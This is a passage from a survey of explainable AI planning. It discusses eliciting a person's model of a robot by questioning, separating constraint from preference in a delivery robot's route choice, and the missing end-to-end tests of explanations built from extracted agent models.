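*Bridging the Gap* treats the listener's model as empty, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the program already has the listener's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this latter assumption unrealistic, because it is tedious for people to describe everything they believe about a robot. It uses a language model to predict where the listener's model differs from the robot's.

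The program can also learn the person's model by asking them questions, as in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020). It starts with a list of preconditions and effects that the person may or may not believe in. If the list has n items, the person could hold any of 2<sup>n</sup> models.

Their example is a real robot, the Fetch, which can topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised. A worker used to an older robot may not know this. The program asks how the worker would get the robot from room A to room B, and the answer reveals what the worker believes:

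| The worker's plan | What the worker thinks moving requires |
|---|---|
| **Move** | neither precaution |
| **Lower the torso, move** | a lowered torso |
| **Tuck in the arm, move** | a tucked arm |
| **Lower the torso, tuck in the arm, move** | both |

The program can also propose a plan and ask whether it would work. To make the answer easy to interpret, it chooses a start state that satisfies every uncertain precondition except the one being tested. If the torso is already down and the worker says the robot still can't move, the worker must believe that the arm has to be tucked in. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm isolates the cause of a failure similarly, but Grover and colleagues ask for simpler answers so that a person doesn't have to work out where a plan fails and what state results.

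In tests on four planning benchmarks, the program needed an average of 3.7 to 3.8 questions when four items were uncertain and 9.3 to 9.4 when ten were. About half the questions asked whether a given plan would work. The program needed only slightly fewer questions than there were uncertain items, but a program that received only yes-or-no answers would need at least ten questions in the worst case to distinguish 2<sup>10</sup> models.

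Ten questions are a lot for someone who only wants to know why a parcel is late, even if a robot in a simulator can handle them easily. A practical system would probably have to ask only about facts that could change the explanation. In the permit example, it could ask whether the robot can take the short road without a permit and skip questions about the gripper.

In these tests a program, rather than a person, answered the questions by planning with the benchmark's true model. The method also assumes that the person always gives the shortest plan, but real people sometimes give longer ones. A careful worker might tuck in the arm every time without believing it necessary, and the method would then record a belief that the worker doesn't have. This is the same mistake as in the full-tank example, but here it comes from the person's habit.

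Mistakes about the user are often easy to notice. If the program wrongly assumes that the user knows about the barrier, it offers no correction, but the user is still puzzled and can ask again. A mistake in the agent's model is more dangerous because the user may be satisfied with the false explanation.

One safeguard is to let the user object. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue in which the robot and the person can correct each other, and neither is assumed to start with the right model. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account that separates what is true from what the agent believes, and also lets the user correct the agent's model. Someone who drives the short road every day could then reject the permit rule. An interrogator should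 still test the disputed rule on the robot, since the user could be wrong too.

### Constraint or preference?

Even a perfect action model might not explain why the robot took the ring road. The model shows that the ring road leads to the customer and that the short road does too if there is no barrier. The robot's choice between them depends on its goals and costs. Reconciliation requires these, but the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, QACE and PCML don't learn them, so somebody has to supply them. A program that assumes the robot minimises travel time, when it actually minimises jolts to the cargo, will look for the wrong kind of explanation.

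A capability model includes some effects of the agent's planning but doesn't give the agent's reasons. For example, the LAO* planner habitually puts block A on C, and Bramblett and colleagues cannot yet tell this kind of preference from a real constraint. If putting A on B has the same cost, a correct model gives no reason to prefer C, and reconciliation would return no corrections because no other plan has a lower cost. If the extracted model wrongly rules out putting A on B, the program could give the false explanation that the planner had no choice.

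Two trials would help separate constraint from preference in the delivery example. The first is to order the robot to take the short road without a permit. The second is to give it a permit, name only the destination, and see which route it picks.

| | With a permit, it takes the short road | With a permit, it still takes the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a permit, the short road fails** | The permit rule is real and explains the detour | The rule is real, but the robot would have taken the ring road anyway |
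| **Without a permit, the short road works** | The robot can do without a permit but avoids doing so | The detour has another cause, such as the cobbles |

The first trial tests the action model, and the second tests the robot's choice. An interrogator that runs only the first trial could learn a perfect model and still give the wrong explanation in the top right case. If the robot's preferences depend on the time of day or on its cargo, the second trial may be inconclusive and need many repetitions.

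These trials only check a suspected reason, and a program also needs a way to suggest reasons. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes doctoral research on when and why agents pursue several intentions, beginning with a way to extract an agent's priorities from its behaviour. A list of priorities could supply the costs that an extracted action model lacks. Like any model learned from observation, the list would need testing, because a robot that always takes the ring road could be avoiding cobbles or traffic, or its map could be missing a more direct road.

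### The missing end-to-end test

Verma and colleagues write that standard explanation generators can use QACE's models, and the file format does seem compatible. But they tested only the models' accuracy, not any explanations made from them. Their earlier user study had people plan using descriptions of capabilities, so it didn't test such explanations either.

A recent paper, *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, reconciles models that disagree about probabilities, so its method would suit the output of QACE and PCML better than the original method. It also includes a user study on types of explanation. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) proposes a way to explain a reinforcement-learning agent but leaves numerical experiments to later work.

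None of these works covers the whole process of extracting a model from a black-box agent, finding out what a person believes about the agent, reconciling the model with those beliefs, and checking whether the person then understands the agent better. End-to-end tests appear to be lacking, so the claim that extracted models can support explanation rests on separate tests of individual steps.

Researchers could run such a test with existing tools. They could take a planning agent whose true model they know, extract one model by watching the agent and another by questioning it, and generate explanations from each. Participants would then predict what the agent will do in new situations, such as after someone gives it a permit. Comparing their predictions with those of people who received explanations from the true model, or no explanations, would show how much harm the extraction errors do.
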